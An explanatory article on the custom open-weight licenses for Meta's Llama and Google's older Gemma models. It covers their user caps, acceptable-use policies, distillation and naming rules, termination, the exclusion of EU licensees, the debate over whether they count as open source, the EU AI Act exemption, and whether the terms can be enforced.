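# Custom open-weight licenses with acceptable-use policies: Llama, Gemma and their successors

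## What do the Llama and Gemma licenses allow and forbid?

A large language model produces text by predicting one word after another. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it further on their own data. Many commercial models run only on their developer's servers, so users must send their requests there, and the developer can cut off accounts it objects to. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for the public to download.

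A developer can publish a model's weights without giving up its legal rights in them. It attaches a license, which sets out what others may do with the model and on what conditions. Many developers choose a standard permissive license such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows any use with minor conditions such as keeping notices. Meta instead wrote custom licenses for its Llama models, as Google did for its Gemma models before 2026. Both companies let others use the models free of charge, including commercially, but require them to follow an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta also requires the very largest technology companies to get its permission first.

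### Where these licenses came from

Lists of forbidden uses are older than Llama. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to 2018 proposals for what became known as Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). They report that about 40,000 software and model repositories used such licenses by the end of 2023.

An early RAIL license covered BLOOM, a multilingual language model that over a thousand volunteer researchers built in the BigScience project in 2021 and 2022. The RAIL Initiative, which maintains one of these licenses, calls BLOOM's the first open license written specifically for a machine-learning model. BigScience (2022) let anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model for free but prohibited thirteen uses, including giving medical advice and predicting that a person will commit a crime. Pistilli, Jernite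 and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stronger Together* that anyone who redistributes a RAIL-licensed model, or a derivative of it, must impose at least the same restrictions on the next recipient. Much of this wording also appears in Google's terms for Gemma.

Meta was more guarded when it announced the first LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It offered the weights under a noncommercial research license and approved applicants case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Less than two weeks later, a 4chan member posted a file for downloading the model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing with researchers. It also seems to have tried to contain the spread, since GitHub told one user that Meta had requested the takedown of a published copy for copyright infringement. By then, according to Fortune (2023),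 anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, under a license that allowed commercial use. Google released the first Gemma models on February 21, 2024, and called them "open models" in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024). Jeanine Banks, a Google vice president, told Fortune (2024) that the company preferred this phrase partly because traditional open-source licenses don't restrict use, and Gemma's terms do.

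### The grant of rights

The core of the Llama license has not changed from Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* to its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the model and to make derivative works from it. The licensee owns the modifications it makes, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. A person accepts the agreement by clicking "I Accept", or just by using or distributing any part of the model.

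Google's grant is much the same in substance. The current *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) allow users to run, reproduce, modify and distribute the models if they follow the terms. Here too, use counts as acceptance, and the terms apply to a copy of Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". Google claims no rights in the text the model generates.

Meta and Google both reserve a right to terminate their licenses for Llama and Gemma. Their grants also omit the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable", which BigScience included in its copyright license for BLOOM.

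### The user cap

The best-known clause of the Llama license, in Section 2, requires a licensee to request a separate license from Meta if the products and services of the licensee and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may grant or refuse the request "in its sole discretion", and the licensee has no rights under the standard license until Meta agrees.

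The user cap applies to a company's monthly users in the calendar month before a model's release. Suppose a company had 600 million monthly users in June 2023 and 720 million in March 2025. Meta (2023) gave July 18, 2023 as the release date of Llama 2, so the company was below the cap for that model and may use it without asking for permission. Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, so the March count puts the company above the cap and it has to ask. It can still use Llama 2, because nothing in the license requires a second count. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) dates Llama 3.2 to September 25, 2024, so whether the company could use that model without asking would depend on how many users it had that August.

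The same wording means that a company with 710 million users in June 2023 would still need permission to use Llama 2 even if it later lost half of them. A start-up founded in 2024, with no large affiliate behind it, could grow to a billion users on Llama 2 without ever being subject to that version's cap.

Monthly active users can include people who don't use an AI product. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives examples that include visitors to an internet service and customers for software or hardware devices, so a phone maker that adds one small Llama feature would presumably have to count everyone with one of its phones. A company that receives Llama inside a finished product from another licensee is exempt from the cap, however large it is.

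In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Gartner analyst Rajesh Kandaswamy said that Llama's user cap looked like a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Robison pointed out that Snapchat had 750 million monthly users and that one forecast put TikTok at 834 million for the year. Meta declined to comment. The Gemma terms contain no user cap.

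### The forbidden uses

Both licenses incorporate a use policy by reference, so breaking the policy breaches the license. Meta's policy for Llama 2 groups prohibited uses under four headings: breaking the law or violating others' rights, activities that risk death or bodily harm, deception, and failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system. The activities prohibited as risking death or bodily harm include "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and operating critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. The prohibited forms of deception include passing off the model's outputs as human-made.

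Some of these prohibitions affect ordinary businesses, and Meta has had to explain them with examples. In one, an electric company that manages the city of Burlington's grid may not use Llama to help manage it. But a firm that the German authorities have registered as an operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama for work unrelated to operating that infrastructure. Meta also invites researchers, government agencies and others to request exceptions for uses the policy forbids, and promises to consider these requests case by case.

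Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) keeps almost everything from the Llama 2 version and adds a ban on circumventing usage restrictions or safety measures, or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. It also extends the military item to activities subject to US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. A new fifth heading prohibits connecting Llama to outside tools designed to generate unlawful content or do harm.

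Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also has four headings: infringing others' rights, dangerous or illegal activities, misinformation and misrepresentation, and sexually explicit content. Google bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, including sexual chatbots, with an exception for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. Finally, it bans automated decisions in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment, healthcare and housing. This last ban oddly appears under the heading on content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a bank that openly used Gemma to screen loan applications could argue that the ban does not apply.

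The Llama and Gemma lists of prohibited uses overlap a good deal. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) finds similar restrictions on defamation and harassment in the Llama, Gemma and BLOOM-style licenses. Much of the conduct that both lists forbid is already illegal in most places, such as fraud or the sexual exploitation of children, so the policies add a contractual claim for the developer to whatever the law provides. The policies matter more where they forbid lawful conduct, and this is where they differ. Meta's policy lists military work as a prohibited use, which Google's does not. Google forbids pornography in general, while Meta's sexual prohibitions concern solicitation, exploitation, violence and minors.

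### Outputs and the "Llama" name

Developers can save a lot of work by having an existing language model write the training data for a new one. This is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another. Meta at first prohibited it in the Llama 2 license, which barred licensees from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives.

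The Llama 3 license kept the ban and added a naming rule. Anyone who used Llama 3 to build or improve a model and then distributed it had to start the model's name with "Llama 3". *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the Llama 3.1 license, released three months later, removed the ban and kept the naming rule but shortened the required name to "Llama".

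| Version | Release date | Month counted for the user cap | Training another language model on outputs | Required badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | Forbidden | None |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | March 2024 | Forbidden | "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | June 2024 | Allowed; if distributed, the new model's name must begin with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
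| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | As for Llama 3.1 | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | As for Llama 3.1 | "Built with Llama" |

The old ban on training with outputs, in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses, mentions only large language models, but Meta says it covers any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". Under Meta's reading, a developer could not train an image classifier on captions written by Llama 2, although the clause as written allows it.

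For later versions of Llama, Meta gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to generate a synthetic dataset, trains a separate model on it and releases that model. The model's name must begin with "Llama". The developer doesn't need to display the "Built with Llama" badge, because the new model might not contain any of Llama or be based on it, and Meta distinguishes this case from a derivative work. On that reading, the developer has few other obligations to Meta.

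Google goes further by defining a "Model Derivative" in the Gemma terms to include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", for example by training it on synthetic data. Even if such a model contains none of Gemma's weights, it comes under the Prohibited Use Policy, and its maker must impose the same restrictions on everyone who receives it. Google took the definition almost word for word from BLOOM's license.

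Gemma's outputs are not derivatives, so a company that publishes an article written by Gemma is not distributing one. The definition of a derivative also depends on purpose. A model that happened to be trained on some Gemma-written web pages, among trillions of other words, would probably fall outside it, though the terms do not address this case or give a threshold.

### Notices, and passing the model on

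Anyone who distributes copies of Llama must include a short text file with Meta's copyright notice. Llama 2 required no other credit. From Llama 3 on, a developer who offers a product or service containing the model must also display the badge prominently on a website, in the user interface or in the documentation. Meta considers the first few sentences of an "about" page prominent enough, but not the last page of a four-page article. Google also requires a notice file, as well as prominent notices on any files the distributor has modified, but it requires no badge or name and grants no license to use its trademarks.

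The licenses differ more in their rules for passing the model on to someone else. A Llama licensee who redistributes the model must supply a copy of the license, and under the use policy must not "allow others to use" Llama for a forbidden purpose. Gemma's terms contain a full pass-through clause, which requires anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative to write the use restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient "as an enforceable provision", give notice of them, and hand over a copy of the terms. Distribution includes offering the model's functions over the internet, so a firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on Gemma has to put Google's prohibitions into its terms of service even if it never gives anyone the weights. Whether the restrictions would bind someone several agreements removed from Google is a question of contract and copyright law.

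### Termination

Meta may terminate the license if the licensee breaches any term, and the licensee must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. Google reserves the same right for Gemma. Neither license distinguishes serious breaches from trivial ones or gives the licensee time to fix them, so as written, forgetting to include a notice file is sufficient grounds for termination.

When the license is terminated, Google's terms require users to delete Gemma and all derivatives in their possession or control, including any model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. Meta's license is less clear. It requires users to delete the "Llama Materials", meaning Meta's model and documentation and any portion of them. A version of Llama that a company has trained further very likely contains such a portion, because it consists largely of Meta's weights with some adjustments. But under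 another clause the company owns its modifications, and the license does not reconcile the two clauses.

The Llama license also ends automatically if a licensee files a lawsuit alleging that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. A publisher that used Llama in its newsroom would lose its license on the day it filed a suit against Meta claiming that the model infringed its copyrights. The Gemma terms have no such clause.

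### The exclusion of European licensees

In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because it feared penalties under EU privacy law. It did so through the use policies for Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In a paragraph after the list of prohibited uses, Meta withholds the basic grant of rights for any multimodal model in the release from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. A French company that downloads such a model therefore has no license to use it for any purpose.

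The paragraph exempts end users of products that incorporate the model, which narrows the exclusion. In Meta's examples, an American company may sell a product built on a multimodal Llama model to customers in the EU. Developers in its EU office may work on the product, because the company holds the license and has its principal place of business outside the EU. Its EU-based affiliates may not take part in development or distribution. An EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company may use the model at work but not for personal projects. The exclusion depends on where the licensee is based, regardless of where its computers or customers are.

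The clause does not apply to text-only models. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether the clause covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and Meta's account replied that the model was text only.

### Two powers that Google reserves

Google reserves the right to update Gemma's Prohibited Use Policy "from time to time". Because the Gemma terms incorporate the policy by referring to a web page, Google can add forbidden uses without releasing a new model or rewriting the terms. The policy requires no advance notice, and it is unclear from the text whether a new prohibition applies to somebody who accepted the terms earlier. Meta's policies mention that the most recent copy is online, but they contain no express right to change the rules for a version already released.

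Google's other power is in section 3.2 of the terms, where it "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage" of Gemma or its derivatives that it reasonably believes violates the terms. This clause also comes from BLOOM's license, but BigScience could restrict use only if it was in violation, while Google needs only a reasonable belief that it is. It is easy to see how Google could restrict use on a service it hosts. The right also applies to weights on a private machine, but the terms don't describe how Google would exercise it there.

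In the first Gemma terms, Google claimed a third power by requiring users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, another provision with a counterpart in BLOOM's license. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected that a main benefit of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Google had dropped the requirement by the April 1 version of its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), less than six weeks after the launch.

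These terms still apply to the older Gemma models. Since Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025), an appendix has determined which models the terms cover. The current version, dated April 1, 2026, refers Gemma 4 users to a separate license, which Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced as Apache 2.0. Willison (2026) also describes the custom terms as applying only to the previous Gemma models. A company still running one of those models benefits from the change only if it moves to Gemma 4.

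## Do these releases count as open source?

Meta has promoted Llama as open source since 2023. Critics object that its license restricts who may use the models and for what, which open-source licenses don't do. They also object that Meta publishes too little, because outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what a model was trained on or how to build another like it. A developer can solve the first problem by changing the license, as Google did with Gemma 4, without solving the second.

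### The case against the Llama license

In software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains a list of criteria called the Open Source Definition and approves the licenses that meet it. Under the definition, a license can't discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavor, meaning kinds of work or activity (point 6).

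In July 2023, the OSI applied points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition to Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It found that the user cap breaches point 5 by restricting commercial use for some users, and that the acceptable-use policy breaches point 6 by forbidding certain purposes. The OSI concluded that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

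This reading of the definition is hard to fault, and either breach would be enough. But the argument also depends on a definition written for software applying to a language model. The OSI was careful to make its case "even assuming" that anyone can validly use the term for such a model.

Both points rest on the OSI's view that users must be able to decide for themselves how and where to use a technology, without having to deal with another party. In *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open* (Hays and Chan, 2023), Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, said that somebody who wanted to use Llama 2 on a problem affecting hundreds of millions of people might have to ask Meta first, and would have nobody to ask if Meta no longer existed.

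The first example doesn't quite work, because growth after a model's release doesn't trigger the cap, as a Meta spokesperson pointed out in the same article. The second is better, because if Meta disappeared, no one could grant a license to a company already above the cap or an exception to the use policy.

The OSI also argues against use restrictions on the grounds that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The license of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, does not limit its use, so people have put it into medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy forbids work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where the OSI thinks a model might do a lot of good. For instance, the policy bans using Llama to run an electric grid, even if the model would run it well. The OSI objects even to the rule that users must obey the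 law, since laws differ from place to place and some are unjust.

But a developer may also treat uncertainty about future uses as a reason for caution, since it can't foresee the bad uses any more than the good ones. The underlying disagreement is about who should decide which uses to forbid.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) defines free software by four freedoms, the first of which (freedom 0) is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In January 2025 it reviewed the Llama 3.1 license and concluded that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". In a passage that Slashdot (2025) quotes, the FSF objected that the license purports to give Meta powers that belong to democratically elected lawmakers.

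In April 2026 the FSF took the same position on RAIL licenses, calling them nonfree and unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it argued that restrictions on use also stop people from using a program for the common good, and that governments and communities have better ways to address injustice. The objection presumably applies to the older Gemma models too, since their terms borrow from BLOOM's RAIL license.

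PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, does not share this view and prefers models that are very open but have a "license which does not allow unethical usage", according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*.

After the FSF reviewed Llama 3.1, the OSI published *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which found that the Llama 3 licenses still failed points 5 and 6. It also objected that the newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union". This overstates the exclusion, which covers only multimodal models and doesn't apply to end users. But the exclusion clearly breaches point 5 for European companies that want to build on those models.

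### What Meta and Google say

Meta's spokesperson told Hays and Chan that Llama 2 came with a "bespoke commercial license" meant to combine open access with responsibility and some protection against misuse. On its FAQ page, Meta still uses almost the same sentence to respond to the question of whether Llama models are open source, without saying yes or no.

The explanation fits the acceptable-use policy but fits the user cap much less well, because a company with 700 million users isn't obviously more likely to misuse a model than a smaller company is. The OSI assumed the cap was about competition. It didn't dispute that Meta might want one, but it objected to calling the result open source.

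Meta seems to have used a looser standard. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, testified that the first LLaMA was not open source, because Meta did not authorize commercial use and vetted the people who downloaded it. A model that most businesses can download and use for free would come much closer to meeting that standard, whatever else its license said.

In an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained about the limits Apple puts on what Meta can build for iPhones, and said he expected open models to overtake closed ones much as Linux had overtaken proprietary versions of Unix. The comparison is awkward. A year earlier, in The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), Stephen O'Grady, an expert on open-source licensing, had asked readers to "imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook".

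One reply to the essay, in the OSI forum thread *Case-in-Point*, suggested more charitably that Zuckerberg might think the OSI's definition covers licenses for source code and doesn't apply to language models. The writer added that in some jurisdictions copyright does not protect the results of AI training, so it is unclear whether an open-source license for them would have legal force there.

Zuckerberg's second essay, in August 2026, focused more on power. He warned against letting a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). A cap that affects only the largest companies doesn't clearly conflict with that aim, but it lets Meta, one of those companies, decide on the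 exceptions. Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's own licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had forbidden using distillation to train a rival language model.

Google has mostly avoided the argument by calling Gemma "open" rather than open source. By the OSI's reasoning, the terms for the older Gemma models would fail on point 6 because Google also forbids whole categories of use. They contain no user cap, so the main objection to Llama under point 5 doesn't apply. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, which has neither kind of restriction, so Google could call that license open source without objection from the OSI.

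### Weights without training data

A change of license does not help people who want to know how the developer made the model. Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which a compiler turns into a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. Point 2 of the Open Source Definition therefore requires a program to include its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes.

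It isn't obvious what the equivalent of source code is for a language model. Developers can change a model's behavior by training its weights further, without seeing the original training data, so one could argue that the weights are the preferred form for modifying the model. But the weights don't show what went into the model, and nobody can rebuild it from them.

The OSI gave its answer in October 2024 with the Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose, and must not have to ask for permission to use it. To make those freedoms practical, the Open Source Initiative requires the developer to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and what it calls data information. This must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent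 system". It includes:

- a full description of the training data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it;
- a list of all the publicly available data and where to find it;
- a list of all the data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee.

Developers who publish only weights have to meet the same standard. To call them "open source weights", they must also supply the code and the data information.

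While drafting the definition, the OSI had volunteers test it on existing models. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists AI2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 among the models that passed. BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed its license terms. Llama 2 did not pass. The OSI describes these results as a learning exercise and does not certify individual models.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, has the opposite problem from BLOOM. Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source organization OpenUK, said that it had a "true open source licence" but was not fully open source, because Meta released only the weights and kept back the training data, code and other components (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Llama 3.1 has both problems. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models' openness,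 lists its license as a custom one that the OSI does not recognize and finds that "nothing is known" about the data Meta used for training.

#### Too little or too much?

Critics of the Open Source AI Definition object most to the fact that it doesn't require developers to publish data they can't legally share. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled a 2024 post *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* argued that collecting and curating the dataset is most of the work on many models, so outsiders without access to it can't take part on equal terms. In another thread, *The Missing Third Leg*, a critic recalled that people used to call software "freeware" if they could use and share it but not study or modify it.

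The Free Software Foundation (FSF) sets a stricter standard than the OSI. FOSS Force quotes the FSF as saying that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data, and the scripts that process the data, respect the four freedoms. In slides presented in February 2025, the FSF said users should be able to retrain the model from scratch as well as adjust it. It left open whether using an application whose training data is unavailable can be morally justifiable. Members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, have also considered a proposal stricter than the OSI's definition.

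The OSI replies that requiring developers to publish all their training data would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where privacy law protects the data. All Things Open points out that such a rule could also force developers to break copyright law, because European exceptions let them train on protected works but not redistribute them. The rule could also limit open-source AI to smaller datasets than proprietary AI can use.

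I think this answer works better for modification than for study. The OSI accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and study is one of its four freedoms. It asks for a description detailed enough that a hospital, say, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. That would help the hospital build a similar model, but it wouldn't let anyone check the original data for errors. The OSI also isn't entirely clear about whether developers must release the data they could share. Its explanation lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide, while the definition itself asks only for descriptions and lists.

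Meta objected that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that earlier definitions don't capture the complexity of current models. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) noted that Meta doesn't fully disclose what goes into Llama. The company still maintained that its models were open source, according to GZERO Media's *What is open source AI anyway*.

Meta is right that the OSI has no monopoly on the term "open source", and the OSI's disagreement with the FSF tends to support that point. The requirement is also demanding by the industry's standards. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, welcomed it for going further than many supposedly open models do, in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024). But neither point makes the Llama license open source. The OSI reached its verdict on Llama 2 more than a year before it had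 a definition of open source AI, and it says it doesn't need that definition to judge Llama 3.

Another approach is to treat openness as a matter of degree instead of applying a yes-or-no label. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) does this and recommends a graded framework for assessing openness. Such a framework suits people who are comparing models, but is less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether an exemption applies.

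### What the label is worth under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the term "open source" legal consequences. The Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, but exempts some providers from some of these duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and make public its weights and information about its architecture and use. The version of the Act in force since July 2026 keeps this exemption.

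| Duty of the provider | Does an open-source model escape it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing for the authorities | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

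Article 53 of the Act imposes the first two duties and the last two, and Article 54 imposes the duty to appoint a representative. The European Commission (2025) explains that the copyright and training-data duties remain because an open license doesn't necessarily reveal much about either subject.

The Act doesn't specify whether a user cap or a list of forbidden uses disqualifies a license. The Commission addressed this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret it.

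The Commission lists "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a license. Its example, a duty to obtain additional licensing above a certain number of monthly active users, names no company but matches the clause in the Llama license. Although the cap affects very few companies, Meta loses the exemption for the whole model because a single disqualifying term is enough. Charging for use above a certain scale would be a separate obstacle, since the Commission counts that as monetization.

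The license for Llama's multimodal models withholds its rights from everyone based in the EU, which probably also conflicts with the Commission's understanding of access. The Commission understands access as the right of anyone interested to obtain the model freely. Providers may verify users for safety reasons, but they may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The Commission is less clear about use restrictions. It first says a license should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on redistribution under the same or comparable conditions. Four paragraphs later it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk and be based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users.

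So a provider doesn't automatically lose the exemption by imposing an acceptable-use policy, but it would have to justify each restriction. A ban on helping people build weapons should be easy to justify. Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure, which the OSI specifically criticized, also has an obvious connection with public safety. Google would have more trouble justifying the ban on pornography in the terms for its older Gemma models, since much of what it forbids is lawful and endangers nobody. Google's right to restrict the use of Gemma remotely also looks hard to justify, because the Commission expects providers to guarantee that they won't use their intellectual property rights to restrict use.

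The Commission thus interprets open source more loosely than the OSI does in both disputes. It allows some restrictions on use that the OSI rejects, and it doesn't require access to the training data. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist because it lacks this data requirement.

The exemption also excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to *Recital 104* of the Act, an open-source license is not a sufficient reason to exempt the providers of these models. When Meta was deciding in September 2026 whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time, Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover a frontier release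 of this kind. Even under Apache 2.0, Meta would still have had to meet the documentation requirements. The exemption is more useful to the provider of a small model such as Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer.

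## Who can enforce the terms, and has anyone done so?

Suppose an electric company downloads Llama and uses it to help run a city's grid, which Meta's use policy forbids. To stop this, Meta would have to find out and then bring a claim that a court would accept. Both steps are harder with an open-weight model than with one that runs on its developer's servers. As of December 2026, no developer of an open-weight model appears to have sued anyone for breaking a use policy.

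### How would the developer find out?

A developer that hosts its own model sees users' requests and can ban people who break the rules. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI banning the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta receives no requests from the electric company, because the model runs on the company's own machines. Meta would have to learn of the breach from something the company published, or from an employee or a journalist.

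*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibited uses. The 12 developers that released their main model's weights prohibited 24.5 uses on average, and the other 18 prohibited 20. Klyman suggests this may be because a developer gives up little by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban, or because open developers often copy a long standard list from a RAIL license. The gap is small compared with the differences within each group, so it may mean nothing.

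*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* describes the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Software companies already use programs that scan code for licensed components. Such a scan might find Llama in the electric company's systems if someone had access to them, but it would be much worse at showing what the company was using Llama for, which is what matters under the policy.

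The paper mentions two techniques that might help. Fingerprinting identifies a model by a distinctive feature, and watermarking puts a detectable pattern into its text. Either could reveal that a public chatbot was secretly running Llama, but neither would help much with the grid, since nobody outside the company sees the output. The paper also suggests a public channel for reporting violations, and warns that academics and small organizations may find it especially hard to track what happens to their models.

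### What could it demand?

If Meta found out about a violation, it could terminate the license and tell the company to delete the model. A company with cautious lawyers might well comply. If the company refused, Meta would have to sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

A copyright claim would be much more useful than a contract claim because it works against anyone who copies the model without permission, not only those who accepted the license. US courts can order an infringer to stop and, for a registered work, can award damages without proof of a loss. In a contract claim, the developer normally has to show what the breach cost it. Meta gives Llama away, so it is hard to say what it loses when someone uses the model to run a power grid. It would have a better case against a company above the user cap, because that company might have paid for a separate license.

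### Is there any copyright in weights?

Open-source licenses are copyright licenses. They permit copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores those conditions is copying without permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court enforced an open-source license on this basis. The same reasoning applies to model weights only if someone owns a copyright in them, since otherwise copying them requires no permission.

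Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think weights probably have no copyright in the United States, for two main reasons. The first is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares writing a prompt for an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they don't choose the billions of individual numbers that result. The second reason is that US copyright law excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

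There are several ways to argue the opposite:

- **Weights resemble compiled software.** Copyright protects a program even in the form of ones and zeros that only a computer can use, and people who download a model copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program comes from code that a person wrote.
- **The developer selected the training data.** US law protects a creative selection of material even if someone else owns the individual items. But developers automate much of the selection, and collecting whatever is available on the internet isn't creative. A carefully curated dataset might qualify, though the developer would still have to show that copying the weights copies the selection.
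- **The model contains the developer's own writing.** A developer could deliberately make a model memorize text that it owns. This would be an awkward argument for AI companies, because authors and musicians who sue them also claim that models contain copies of their work.
- **The developer wrote the software that runs the model.** That software probably does have copyright, but users can run the weights with other software.

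A German court has accepted a version of the musicians' argument. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the Munich Regional Court mostly sided with GEMA, a music rights group that had sued OpenAI over song lyrics its models could reproduce almost word for word. The ruling, which was not yet final, concerns songwriters' rights in their lyrics, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI owns any rights in the weights.

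No court seems to have decided the ownership question. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also think copyright in weights is unlikely but note that there is "no settled precedent". Henderson and Lemley focus on US law and cite scholars who see similar problems in Canada and the EU.

Meta might lose even if it holds copyright in the weights. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are ordinary promises. Only breaking a condition can infringe copyright, and in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) an appeals court required a connection between the broken term and the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A rule against running a power grid has no obvious connection with copying. Meta would probably have to terminate the license and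 then sue over any copies the company kept.

### Who has accepted the contract?

The electric company can't easily deny that it made a contract. People who download Llama from its official repositories must click to accept the license, and US courts generally enforce click-through agreements. Henderson and Lemley concede that a court might hold these users to at least some of the terms.

The terms are harder to enforce against someone who gets the model from a third party. People regularly upload copies of models with the license changed or missing, and a person who downloads one of these may never see Meta's terms. The Llama and Gemma licenses both treat use of the model as acceptance. But Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are skeptical of terms that a website links to without making sure visitors notice them. A clause that binds people who never saw it would be even harder to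 defend.

Google's pass-through clause is meant to deal with this by creating a chain of contracts. If a distributor leaves the restrictions out of its agreement with a recipient, Google can pursue the distributor, but the recipient has promised nothing. If the distributor includes them, the recipient has promised the distributor to follow them, but the distributor may have no interest in suing. Klyman cites an argument that RAIL licenses are ineffective because licensees don't have to enforce the restrictions against the people they supply, and the developer can't enforce them against those people either. Google might reply that recipients' promises to distributors were made for Google's benefit, but that would be a new argument for a court to consider.

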